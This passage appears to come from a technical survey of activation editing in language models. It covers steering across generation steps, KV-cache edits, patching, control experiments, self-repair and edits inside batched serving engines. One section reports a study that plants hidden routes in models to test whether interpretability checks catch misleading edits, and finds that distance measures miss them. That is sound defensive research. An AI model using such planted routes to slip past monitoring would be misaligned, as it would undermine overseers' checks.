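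By default, the software uses the shortcut only if it at least halves the time an edited pass takes in a trial. The measured time excludes building the cache and rechecking results, and Li and colleagues do not report a speed-up for the whole experiment.

The shortcut doesn't work for edits at the symbols, because those edits change the keys and values of later tokens. When Li and colleagues separately zeroed the same heads at those positions, they removed at most 5.9% of the effect. But they had chosen the heads for their influence at the final token, so other heads could still matter earlier in the prompt. Finding them would require a new search at those positions, in which far less of each run could be reused.

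## Keeping an edit in force while the model generates text

An edit to a prompt token runs once, during prefill. Each token the model then generates goes through the layers in its own pass, and the edit doesn't apply to it unless the hook runs again. The first edit still has some influence on later tokens through the key-value cache. Applying an edit once is therefore a different experiment from repeating it during generation, even with the same site, value and operation.

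### What a single edit leaves behind

Suppose a model has 32 layers and we edit the residual stream after layer 12 at the last token of "Time flies". Layers 13 to 32 compute that token's keys and values from the edited stream and store them in the cache. The keys and values from layers 1 to 12 are unchanged. The edit can also change the first new token directly, since the model predicts it from the stream at "flies".

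If that new token is still "fast", the model computes its first 12 layers exactly as it would without the edit. From layer 13 on, attention heads can use the edited keys and values at "flies". But the residual stream at the output of layer 12 is unedited at "fast" and every later token.

The two-layer toy model with embeddings 1, 2 and 3 can put numbers on this. Let the model generate a fourth token with embedding 4, and let the edit add 10 after layer 1:

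| Tokens edited | New token after layer 1 | New token after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 44 |
| Last prompt token | 14 | 54 |
| New token | 24 | 64 |
| Both | 24 | 74 |

Editing the prompt token adds 10 to the new token's final value, all through attention. Editing the new token adds 20, because the extra 10 stays in its residual stream and the token gains another 10 by attending to itself.

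Each head's attention weights sum to one, so the share that goes to an edited prompt token can shrink as the text grows. If a head spread its attention evenly, each token would get 6.7% with 15 tokens in the text and 0.2% with 500. Attention is usually uneven, so an edit's effect can last much longer at a token that gets a large share.

An edit can also persist through the text the model generates. If it changes the first word of an answer to "Sorry", that word is in the context of every later forward pass, just as if a user had typed it. The word would remain there even if the server deleted every edited value from the cache.

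Software can also generate text without a cache, by recomputing the whole sequence for each new token. This changes what a hook has to do:

| Edit | With a cache | Without a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Runs in prefill, and its keys and values stay | Must run on the same prompt tokens in every pass |
| Generated tokens only | Runs on one token per decode step | Must run on all tokens generated so far, in every pass |
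| All tokens | Runs on every token in every pass | The same |
| One decode step | Runs once, and its keys and values stay | Affects one prediction, unless it runs again at that position |

A hook that runs at a single step can produce different text with the cache on than with it off, even though caching is only meant to save time.

### How a hook misses its target

Researchers often write a hook for a whole prompt and then reuse it for generation. After prefill, the decoding loop in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* passes the model only the newest token, with a separate record of its place in the sequence. With a 20-token prompt, the hook first receives 20 rows and then one row at a time, so its indices change meaning:

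| Index in the hook | During prefill | During each decode step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Eighth prompt token | No such row |
| 0 | First prompt token | Newest token |
| −1 | Last prompt token | Newest token |

In PyTorch, asking for row 7 of a one-row array raises an error, but asking for the slice from 7 to 8 returns an empty array, so the edit does nothing, without warning. The index −1 is riskier because it always selects the last row, so a user who wants to steer only the last prompt token also steers every generated token.

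A hook can also run twice on the same text if a caller passes the prompt again together with its cache. The model processes it as a second copy of the prompt, and the hook edits that copy too. An answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Correct input_ids when passing past_key_values* explains that a caller must pass only tokens that are not yet in the cache, because the attention layers join the cached keys and values to the new ones.

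Sometimes an edit's hook never runs. The server may reuse the prompt's keys and values cached from an earlier request, so the model doesn't recompute the prompt token being edited. The answer may also end before the edit's starting condition is met. A server can show these failures by returning a list of the positions and steps at which each edit ran.

### Counting steps, starting and stopping

An interface needs to define "step 1", which could mean either prefill or the first decode step. Generating 300 tokens takes one prefill and 299 decode steps, because prefill predicts the first new token. An edit that starts at the first decode step can therefore change the second new token but not the first. An interface could avoid the ambiguity by numbering every token from the start of the prompt and separately marking which tokens the model generated.

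An edit must receive the step number to act only at a particular step. The interpretability library mlxterp applies edits at every generation step, according to its guide *Text Generation with Interventions*. Users can also supply a function that receives the step number, the new token and the logits, and can stop generation. The guide's examples show how to end a text at step 5, but they don't pass the step number to the edit or show how to edit only at that step.

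*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses a more demanding schedule to make reasoning models spend less time checking their own work. It adds a vector at each paragraph break in the model's reasoning, starting at the 256th generated token. To support this, a server must count generated tokens, check whether the newest one ends a paragraph, and track whether the reasoning has started or finished. On the 1,319 questions of a school maths test, Qwen3-1.7B generated 45.8% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. The length of the delay made little difference to the saving, which ranged from 44.2% to 51.5% in a development test with delays of 0, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens.

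Switching off the hook stops an edit but leaves the edited keys and values in the cache. To remove their influence, the server must recompute everything from the first edited token onward, about 800 tokens if the edit began at position 200 of a 1,000-token text. Even then, the text generated under the edit remains.

The same issue arises between turns of a conversation. If the server continues from the existing cache, an edit made in the first turn still affects the second. If it recomputes the cache from the conversation's text, the edit is lost unless the request specifies it again. Some experiments edit one turn and measure the effect on the next, so users need to be able to choose either behavior and to set the exact wording of an earlier reply.

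### Editing the cache directly

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, skip the residual stream and edit the cache once, between prefill and the first decode step. They wanted small models to reason before answering. To build the edit, they compared prompts whose worked examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answer. The average differences in the last token's keys and values became steering vectors S_k and S_v, one pair for each layer. At one position in the new prompt, the method then changes every layer's cached key K and value V:

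K′ = K + c_k S_k and V′ = V + c_v S_v

The two strengths can be very different. In one set of tests the best were about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values.

Editing the cached keys and values at every layer doesn't make the changes build up from one layer to the next. The cached entries have already been computed, so changing those in layer 5 leaves those in layer 6 as they were. By contrast, if a hook adds a vector to the residual stream after layer 5, the stream entering layer 6 is already different when a second hook adds another vector.

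Editing the last prompt token's cached keys and values is too late to affect the first new token, because the model has already used that prompt token to predict it. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline, which can attend to the edited entry before the model generates the first new token.

They compared this with continuous steering, which added a vector to each new token, on six models and four benchmarks. By the accuracies they report for deterministic decoding, cache steering did better than the unedited model in 20 of the 24 combinations and better than continuous steering in 19. It beat the prompt "Let's think step by step" in only 13. Llama-3.2-3B shows how uneven the results were:

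| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | Continuous steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 74.3 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 68.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 |

The effect on answer length was clearer. Llama-3.2-1B's answers averaged 122 tokens without the edit, 162 with the prompt and 291 with cache steering. One edit at one position changed the form of a whole answer, although an answer that opens by laying out the problem would probably continue in that style anyway.

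Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as with no edit, while continuous steering took about 15. Belitsky and colleagues present this difference as an inherent advantage of cache steering. But Jin and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector barely affected speed, so much of the extra time may come from the software library that ran the hooks.

The method needs write access that hooks on the residual stream don't provide. The user must be able to read keys and values to build the vectors, and to modify the cached keys and values after prefill. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values for one position take up about 131 kB across all layers at two bytes per number, compared with 8.2 kB for one residual stream vector. *Memory Inception* (2026) requires more access because it adds new cache entries, which have no matching token in the visible text, instead of shifting existing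 ones.

### Steering briefly or throughout

A less invasive option is to steer the residual stream for a few tokens and then stop. *One Token Can Be Enough* tests this by steering either one or five tokens, starting with the last prompt token. In one example, the model received a request for drug synthesis instructions. After an edit to the last prompt token alone, it began its response with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering.

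Across four models and five tasks, these short edits kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less harm to general ability, though continuous steering still gave stronger control in some settings. In one task, the model had to reason through a maths problem and then format its final answer in a certain way. Steering at the start affected the formatting, even though the edit ended long before the answer. The paper leaves open whether the effect persists through a lasting internal state or through the generated text.

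It also works out how much stronger a single edit must be to replace several weaker ones. For one attention head, the matching strength is

β = λ × (attention to all the steered tokens) / (attention to the one token)

where λ is the original strength. Suppose four tokens steered at 0.1 receive attention weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. To replace all four edits with one at the last of these tokens, β is 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.3. In a test with 128 steered tokens, this formula picked out the strength with the smallest error in the head's output. But the weights differ between heads and change with every new token, so no single strength can match continuous steering throughout an answer.

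Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reduces the strength gradually. Constant steering with a sparse autoencoder feature often made the model repeat a word, as in "Since Since Since". The replacement is

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

where t is the generation step, starting from 0, and ω and k control the rate of decay. For example, with α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength falls to 75 at the next step and 22 at the one after, and is below 1 by step 8. Xie's settings for maths problems had a similar effect, since the strength reached about 1 after eight or nine steps. The vector starts the model on a step-by-step solution and then has almost no direct influence on the rest.

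*Steer Like the LLM* varies the steering strength from token to token, on the grounds that prompting affects some tokens more than others. An interface can support the decaying schedule by accepting a list of strengths, one for each step. If the strengths depend on the activations, the interface has to compute them during generation.

### What happens over long outputs

Over a long output, the effect of steering may fade or the text may become incoherent. The evidence for incoherence is stronger. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 for prompting. That average doesn't separate long outputs from short ones, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which one kind of vector made text less fluent when applied over several steps.

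For an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write 529 passages of up to 150 tokens, each continuing from the most recent ones. They made the writing calmer or stormier by adding a steering vector at the newest token on every decode step. Another model judged 65% of the passages degenerate because they were incoherent, had drifted from the story or sounded like a chatbot. Without steering, 50% were degenerate, so most of the degeneration came from the model continuing its own output.

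A second test measured how much the existing text affected new passages. Without intervention, 82% of new passages were clean when the previous ten were clean, but only 28% were clean when the previous ten were all degenerate. Always steering away from degenerate text made no detectable difference. Detecting bad passages and regenerating them raised the share of clean passages by 15 percentage points in contaminated contexts. For long outputs, letting users reject text and resume from an earlier point may be more useful than letting them steer more strongly.

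Vitenko found no sign that the steering effect faded. Of the 31st to 50th paragraphs in the model's answers, 46.8% began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait" without steering, 43.1% with a random vector, and none with the steering vector. Steering only at paragraph breaks, which were 3% to 5% of the tokens, may have kept the edits from building up. But the count covers only certain English expressions, and full-strength steering made the model switch to Chinese in 37% of its responses to competition problems, so the count may have missed some expressions of doubt.

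To find out how much of the effect came from the cache, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without the edits. For the roughly 1% of tokens that came right after an edited paragraph break, the edit typically changed the probability by a factor of 793. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio between the probabilities with and without the edits was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. In this case, the repeated edits changed how paragraphs opened, and the new wording probably caused most of the remaining effect.

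### Concept injection

Anthropic's concept-injection experiments, first released in 2025, depend on controlling when an edit starts and stops. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tests whether a model can report a change to its own activations. Lindsey tells the model in the prompt that researchers may inject a "thought" and asks whether it notices one. A hook adds a vector for a concept such as "dust" from the line break before "Trial 1" through the answer.

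At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It made no such reports in 100 trials without an injection. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, the steering could have made it write about the concept, and it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Another experiment edits activations during an earlier turn. The model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the researcher forces its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually calls it an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept "bread" while the model processed the original sentence, it more often claimed that the word was intentional. Injecting the same concept after the forced reply, during the follow-up question,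 had no similar effect. To compare these two cases, a researcher needs an interface that can steer part of a conversation rather than only the whole.

Later studies stop the edit at different points. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) ends the injection with the user's turn in one experiment and continues it through the answer in the others. For one model, the first two experiments covered 15 layers, 5 strengths and 821 concepts, or 61,575 trials, so rerunning them after a timing mistake would take a lot of compute.

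In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) test the effect of the cache alone. They inject a concept into layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processes a fixed first turn. Then they switch the edit off, keep the cache and ask the model whether a concept was injected. Since the text is the same in every trial, the model can detect the injection only through the cached keys and values.

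With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. However, answers to some unrelated questions that the model often gets wrong shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in Llama-3.3-70B the document made detection less accurate. The results are therefore weaker evidence for introspection than for the cache carrying information about the edit.

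This is compatible with Vitenko's finding that cached edits barely changed later tokens. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues edited a whole turn at 22 layers, whereas Vitenko edited about one token in a hundred at a single layer. Information in the cache may also have little effect until a later question makes it relevant. A researcher who sees no change in the next few tokens can't assume that an earlier edit no longer has any effect.

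### Patching while the text diverges

Steering can use the same vector at every step, but patching needs a value from a source run, which may not have a matching one during generation. Suppose we patch from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". The source run continues with "Paris, the capital of France" and the destination run with "Rome and dates from the first century". At the third new token, the source value belongs to "the" and the destination value to "dates", so copying the source value over the destination value changes the word as well as the landmark. Even if the two continuations are identical before patching, a successful patch changes the destination's text.

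One solution is to force the same text in both runs, so that every token has a counterpart. Because the text is known in advance, the model can process it in a single pass. This measures how the patch changes the probability of that text, but not what the model would have written. Vitenko's cache test has the same limitation.

A researcher can also force the text up to a chosen point and then let the runs continue freely. Vitenko did this with steering on 387 maths questions, branching each solution once the model's answer had stayed the same at four checks in a row. After the branch, unsteered runs generated another 2,388 reasoning tokens on average and reached 53.2% accuracy, while steered runs generated another 588 and reached 53.0%. Both branches began with identical text, so earlier differences in wording could not explain the gap in length. For patching, this method would provide matched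 source values only in the forced part.

Another option is to store one source value and write it at every step. This takes little compute, but overwriting the whole residual stream after layer 12 would erase what the model had computed about the newest word. Layers 13 to 32 would start from the same vector each time, and only attention to earlier tokens would make one step differ from the next, so the model would probably begin to repeat itself. Reusing a value is safer when the edit replaces only one head's output or one direction, because most of the information about the current word survives.

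The third approach recomputes the source value at each step. After the destination run generates a token, the server appends it to the source text too. Both runs process the token, and the server copies the source activation into the destination run at the chosen layer. The two values then belong to the same token and differ only because of what came before it. But the source text may soon read "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", which the model would be unlikely to write itself, and later source activations may reflect that contradiction.

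Keeping two runs in step roughly doubles the computation. For a 15-token source prompt and 500 new tokens, the source run processes 515 tokens if it has its own cache, or about 133,000 if the server rebuilds the cache at every step. With a network delay of 0.1 seconds per step, sending each activation through the client would add 50 seconds. To make this practical, the server would have to accept both prompts in one request, give each its own cache, and add each token generated by the destination run to both.

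## What a successful edit shows, and the control edits needed to show it

Researchers usually edit activations to support a claim such as "the model uses this activation to choose the next name". The evidence is that the output changed as expected. Getting from that evidence to the claim takes several steps, and each can fail:

| Step in the argument | How it can fail | Edits that test it |
|---|---|---|
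| The content of the edit changed the output | Any equally large push would have done the same | Random directions of equal size |
| The edit did what the model's own activation does | The edit was far larger than any natural change | The same direction at natural size, and the natural activation itself |
| Later layers used the new value as what it supposedly represents | The edit only pushed towards one answer | The same edit before a different next step, and adding a vector then subtracting it |
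| The effect took the model's usual route | The edit opened a route that ordinary prompts never use | Patching the whole component, and holding later neurons to their normal ranges |

If an edit leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use the edited activation, because other components can compensate for the edit. To test for this, a researcher has to edit several sites at once or freeze some of them.

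### An edit that passes

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. In one version of the task, the states behave like the quaternions 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign, and a move multiplies the state by i, j, −i or −j. The model can work out the unsigned part from a tally of the moves, but it has to track their order to get the sign, because i × j is k but j × i is −k. A second version uses different multiplication rules.

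Suppose the state is i and the next move is j, so the next state should be j × i = −k. The edit moves the layer-12 activation at the sign token towards its usual value for −i, but leaves the text as i. If the model computes from the edited value, it will give j × (−i) = k.

To make the edit, Shih and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for the two signs and kept only the part along 16 directions that separate them. The next sign followed the edited state on 80% of items in the quaternion task and 91% in the other. Edits along 16 random directions, or outside the chosen 16, succeeded on about 2% of items.

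That result alone could come from a push towards the opposite sign, since flipping a state's sign always flips the next state's sign. So they also changed the move. With the state edited to −i, the move j should give k and the move −j should give −k. The model's answer matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 and 68 percentage points in the two tasks. In another test, they copied the activation from a real prompt whose next sign was the opposite of what the current move required. The model's answer matched the current move on 80% and 90% of items.

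A model trained only to give final answers stayed at chance under the same edit, although a probe could decode the sign perfectly from its activations. The edit worked on the other model because training had taught it to compute from the states it wrote down. The experiment is therefore a clear but artificial positive example.

Ordinary steering can look almost as good if judged only by the model's outputs. Shih and colleagues built a function vector, a steering vector made from the average outputs of a few attention heads, for the quaternion task. It produced the intended next state on 64% of new items. But only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay within the 16 directions, so it was mostly a different edit.

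### Steering at many times the natural size

The next experiment tested function vectors on changing present-tense verbs to the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and on translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a query. A shuffled version kept the same words but paired them wrongly, for example "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro", so it no longer demonstrated the task.

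The researchers edited the final token of the shuffled prompt to see which edits would restore the right answer. They used 64 new prompts per model and measured how much each edit raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. A score of 1 equals the average gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
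|---|---|---|
| Natural activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the steering vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's steering vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

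"Natural size" is the distance between the correct and shuffled prompts' activations at the chosen layer. The full steering vectors were 77 times the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Copying the activation from the correct prompt did not work, and neither did the steering vector at natural size. Both should have worked if steering worked by recreating that activation.

Llama responded to the right vector but not to the comparison directions. In Qwen, a vector for another task did at least as well as the right one, so the right vector's success is weak evidence about its content. With 64 prompts, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the steering vector runs from 0.38 to 0.72 in Qwen and from 0.60 to 1.08 in Llama.

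The near-zero scores for the one-layer patch are less surprising given that the reference patch includes the last layer, where it gives the model the correct prompt's finished prediction for the next token. Patching almost any single earlier layer would do worse. The researchers also added the function vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but took them from heads in later layers. At the layers where they added the vectors, the model may not yet have gathered the task information at the final token, in which case copying that token's activation could not have worked.

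Shih and colleagues add that the information may be stored at earlier tokens, where the activations stayed shuffled. They also tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The experiment shows that a steering vector can succeed without recreating a natural activation, but not how often this happens.

Another test adds the vector at its usual layer and subtracts it at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect would survive the subtraction. Across 14 vectors, two models and four tasks, early subtraction always eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at around layer 22 or later in Qwen and layer 18 or later in Llama.

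An interface can support this test by allowing two additions in one request, at different layers and with opposite strengths. Steering at natural size needs a separate strength for each prompt, which the user can calculate after reading both activations. The reference patch needs about 20 overwrites per prompt in Qwen. That is about 150 kB of activations, or less than 10 MB for all 64 prompts.

### Different vectors with the same effect

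Even a vector that passes these tests may not be the only one that would. Suppose each unit added to the first number of an activation raises a logit by 3, and the second number has no effect. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) then steer equally well, and the output can't show which one the model "really" uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. If J is the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the logits, any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 can be added to a steering vector v without changing the result:

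J(v + v₀) = Jv

One study tested five traits, such as politeness and formality, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the measured trait by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations.

But those random vectors had length 1, whatever the length of v, so they may have been too short to have much effect. In a separate test, the added vector was as long as v, and it moved the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering had. The proof also holds only for small edits, and Venkatesh and Kurapath did not directly check that the directions in question have no effect under J. The experiments therefore don't show that most of the activation space is irrelevant. Still, a vector's success doesn't rule out other vectors that would work as well. A user who wants to compare them needs to see the logits, since two edits can produce equally polite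 text from quite different predictions.

### Patching a direction the model may not use

Patching along a single direction, instead of replacing the whole activation, raises a related problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a network that copies its input to its output. The network has three hidden units, and its output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 has no connection to the output, and unit 2 is always 0.

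| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination, input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patched along units 1 and 2 equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch sets the sum of units 1 and 2 to its source value, 5, and leaves their difference at 1. The output becomes 5, as if the patch had found where the network stores its input, even though unit 3 carries the input. One of the patched units has different values for the source and original inputs but can't affect the output. The patch uses that difference to switch on the other unit, which normally does nothing.

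Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the intended answer. The direction was supposed to carry the order of the two names. They then removed the part of it that doesn't affect later computation. This part is large for the MLP, because its output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

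| Patch at the final token | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without the unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, the trained direction works well only if it includes a part that has no effect on its own, and replacing the whole activation doesn't work at all. The researchers could find an effective direction by searching even after they had replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

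Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to unit 3 of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct direction. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the full change, so the correct direction would fail the test as well.

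That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If we rescale it to length 1, it restores the whole change, but so does the readable part of the illusory direction. The two readable parts point the same way because the network has a single output, so the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in such a small network.

The reply's other objections concern the evidence from real models. The MLP patch that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues still consider the reduction significant, because several components contribute to this task and three with the same effect would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. As the reply points out, such a direction may simply produce the answer seen in training.

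Both groups found that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the order of the names and that the MLP carries almost none of it. Wu and colleagues see the odd geometry as an ordinary fact about networks. For a researcher who wants to know whether this MLP carries the order, the most useful number is the −8%, which an ordinary whole-component patch gives. An interface that offers patching along a direction should therefore also offer the whole-activation patch at the same site.

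### Edits outside the model's normal range

A steering vector can open an unused route even when nobody has trained it to. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* constructs an example with two classes, A and B, and a hidden unit that computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then answers "A", as intended, but only because the unit has risen to 0.5, which it never does on a natural input. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives "A" in some contexts and a third class, C, in others, so one successful test can miss side effects.

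Measuring how far an edited activation lies from normal ones can fail to detect a misleading success. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tested this safeguard by planting hidden routes in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every unedited test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful edits depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at detecting these misleading successes, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading edits tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

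A better test reruns the edited pass while keeping each later-layer MLP neuron at the final token within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer. If the answer's lead disappears, the edit depended on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of range. It did much worse when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

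For this test, an interface needs an operation that keeps activations within set limits at thousands of neurons in one pass. The limits take up little space: in GPT-2 small, a lower and an upper limit for each of the 3,072 neurons in eight layers take about 98 kB at two bytes per number. The server has to apply the limits during the run, as it does when removing a direction at many layers.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful whole-activation patches, mean-difference edits and DAS patches depended on neurons leaving their normal range, which is fairly reassuring about ordinary edits. When DAS was forced to avoid the main directions along which activations vary, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. But on planted routes that kept every neuron in range, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes, so it can't rule such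 routes out.

### When other components make up for the edit

An ablation that barely changes the output can also mislead. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer can make another compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text, using resample ablation. It occurred for many heads in later layers but was incomplete, so removing them still had a small effect.

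Ablating components one at a time can understate a component's importance and also miss its backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads to see whether eight known backup heads would stand out. Ranking them by single ablations scored 0.60, where 0.5 is again chance. The score rose to 0.94 when the researchers first removed the three main heads that copy the right name and then measured how much more each remaining head mattered. This control needs several ablations in one run, and the interface must let the user vary one while keeping the others in place.

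The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already there in the unedited model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons in steps, with a dose λ that is 1 for the original value, −1 for the value from a matching statement of the opposite kind, and 0 halfway between. For most of the later units they examined, the contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

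contribution = b + γλ

If b = 1 and γ = −3, the unit contributes −2 in the unedited model, so it pushes against the right answer. It contributes 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. An ablation that compares only two of these points makes the unit look like a backup switching on, although its response to the main neuron never changed.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with R² values of 0.65 to 0.91. This is evidence against a sudden switch, but another smooth curve might fit just as well, and the response levels off beyond λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share with negative slopes may differ for other units.

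The experiment needs an interface that can write in-between values. It also needs one that can store activations from edited runs, as path patching does, and many interfaces would lack this ability. To measure a later unit at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues overwrite it with its value from a run on the matching statement in which they have also edited the main neuron.

Freezing other components measures repair more directly. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 2. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by only 1. If the user also freezes the neuron by overwriting it with its value from the unedited run, the logit difference falls by 3. Comparing the two results shows that the neuron's change offset 2 of the 3 in the first ablation. Freezing every later head and MLP leaves only the head's direct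 effect, which can be much larger than the change from ablating the head alone.

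## Edits inside a shared serving engine

An edit is easiest when one researcher has a model to themselves and runs one prompt at a time. A shared serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang gets its speed from optimisations that rely on assumptions about the forward pass, and an edit can break those assumptions. Sometimes this causes an error, but more often the engine returns ordinary-looking text even though the edit was applied to the wrong tokens or to none at all.

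### Several requests in one array

Before every forward pass, the engine packs the current requests' tokens into a new array, with one row per token. Suppose a batch contains three requests:

| Request | Stage | Rows in the array | Positions in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prefill, 5 tokens | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| B | Decode, 1 token | 5 | 27 |
| C | Prefill, 4 tokens | 6–9 | 0–3 |

The engine records that requests A, B and C start at rows 0, 5 and 6 of the array, which has 10 rows. To steer only request C, a hook adds the vector to rows 6 to 9. To edit only C's position 2, it adds 2 to C's starting row and edits row 8. A hook written for a single prompt would add the vector to the whole array and steer all three users' text.

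The boundaries are valid for only one pass. In the next pass, each request contributes one new token, so C has row 2. If A then finishes, C moves up to row 1. The array doesn't record that this row is C's sixth token, so the engine must also count how many of each request's tokens it has already processed.

Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in for vLLM, reads the boundaries and the request identifiers in every pass and edits only the matching rows. Users can therefore steer one request and read activations from another in the same batch.

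### Long prompts in chunks

Processing a long prompt in one pass would delay every other user's next token, so engines often split the prompt across several passes. At 2,048 tokens per pass, a 10,000-token prompt takes five passes. The first two cover 4,096 tokens, so position 5,000 is in the third pass, at row 904 of the request's share of the array. A hook that runs only in the request's first pass would miss that position. A hook meant to edit the final prompt token by editing the last row in each prefill pass would edit the last token of all five chunks.

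An engine that runs short of memory can also interrupt a request, discard its keys and values, and recompute them later. It can then process the already generated tokens together, as if they were part of the prompt, and an edit tied to decode steps would miss them. Numbering tokens from the start of the text avoids both problems, as it does with generation steps.

### Recorded GPU commands

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one at a time. To save launch time, an engine can record the whole sequence as a CUDA graph and replay it without involving the CPU. Blum and colleagues explain that engines record graphs for a fixed set of batch sizes and pad each batch to fit. Every replay uses the same array shapes and memory addresses.

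A PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so a replay skips it. A hook attached after the recording therefore has no effect. If the hook was there during the recording, the graph includes its GPU operations but not its Python decisions. For example, a test of whether to steer a request runs once, during the recording, and its result applies to every replay.

One solution is to record an edit that always runs and to control it with numbers stored at a fixed address. The engine reserves space for the vector v and for a mask m, which holds one number per row:

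h′ = h + mαv

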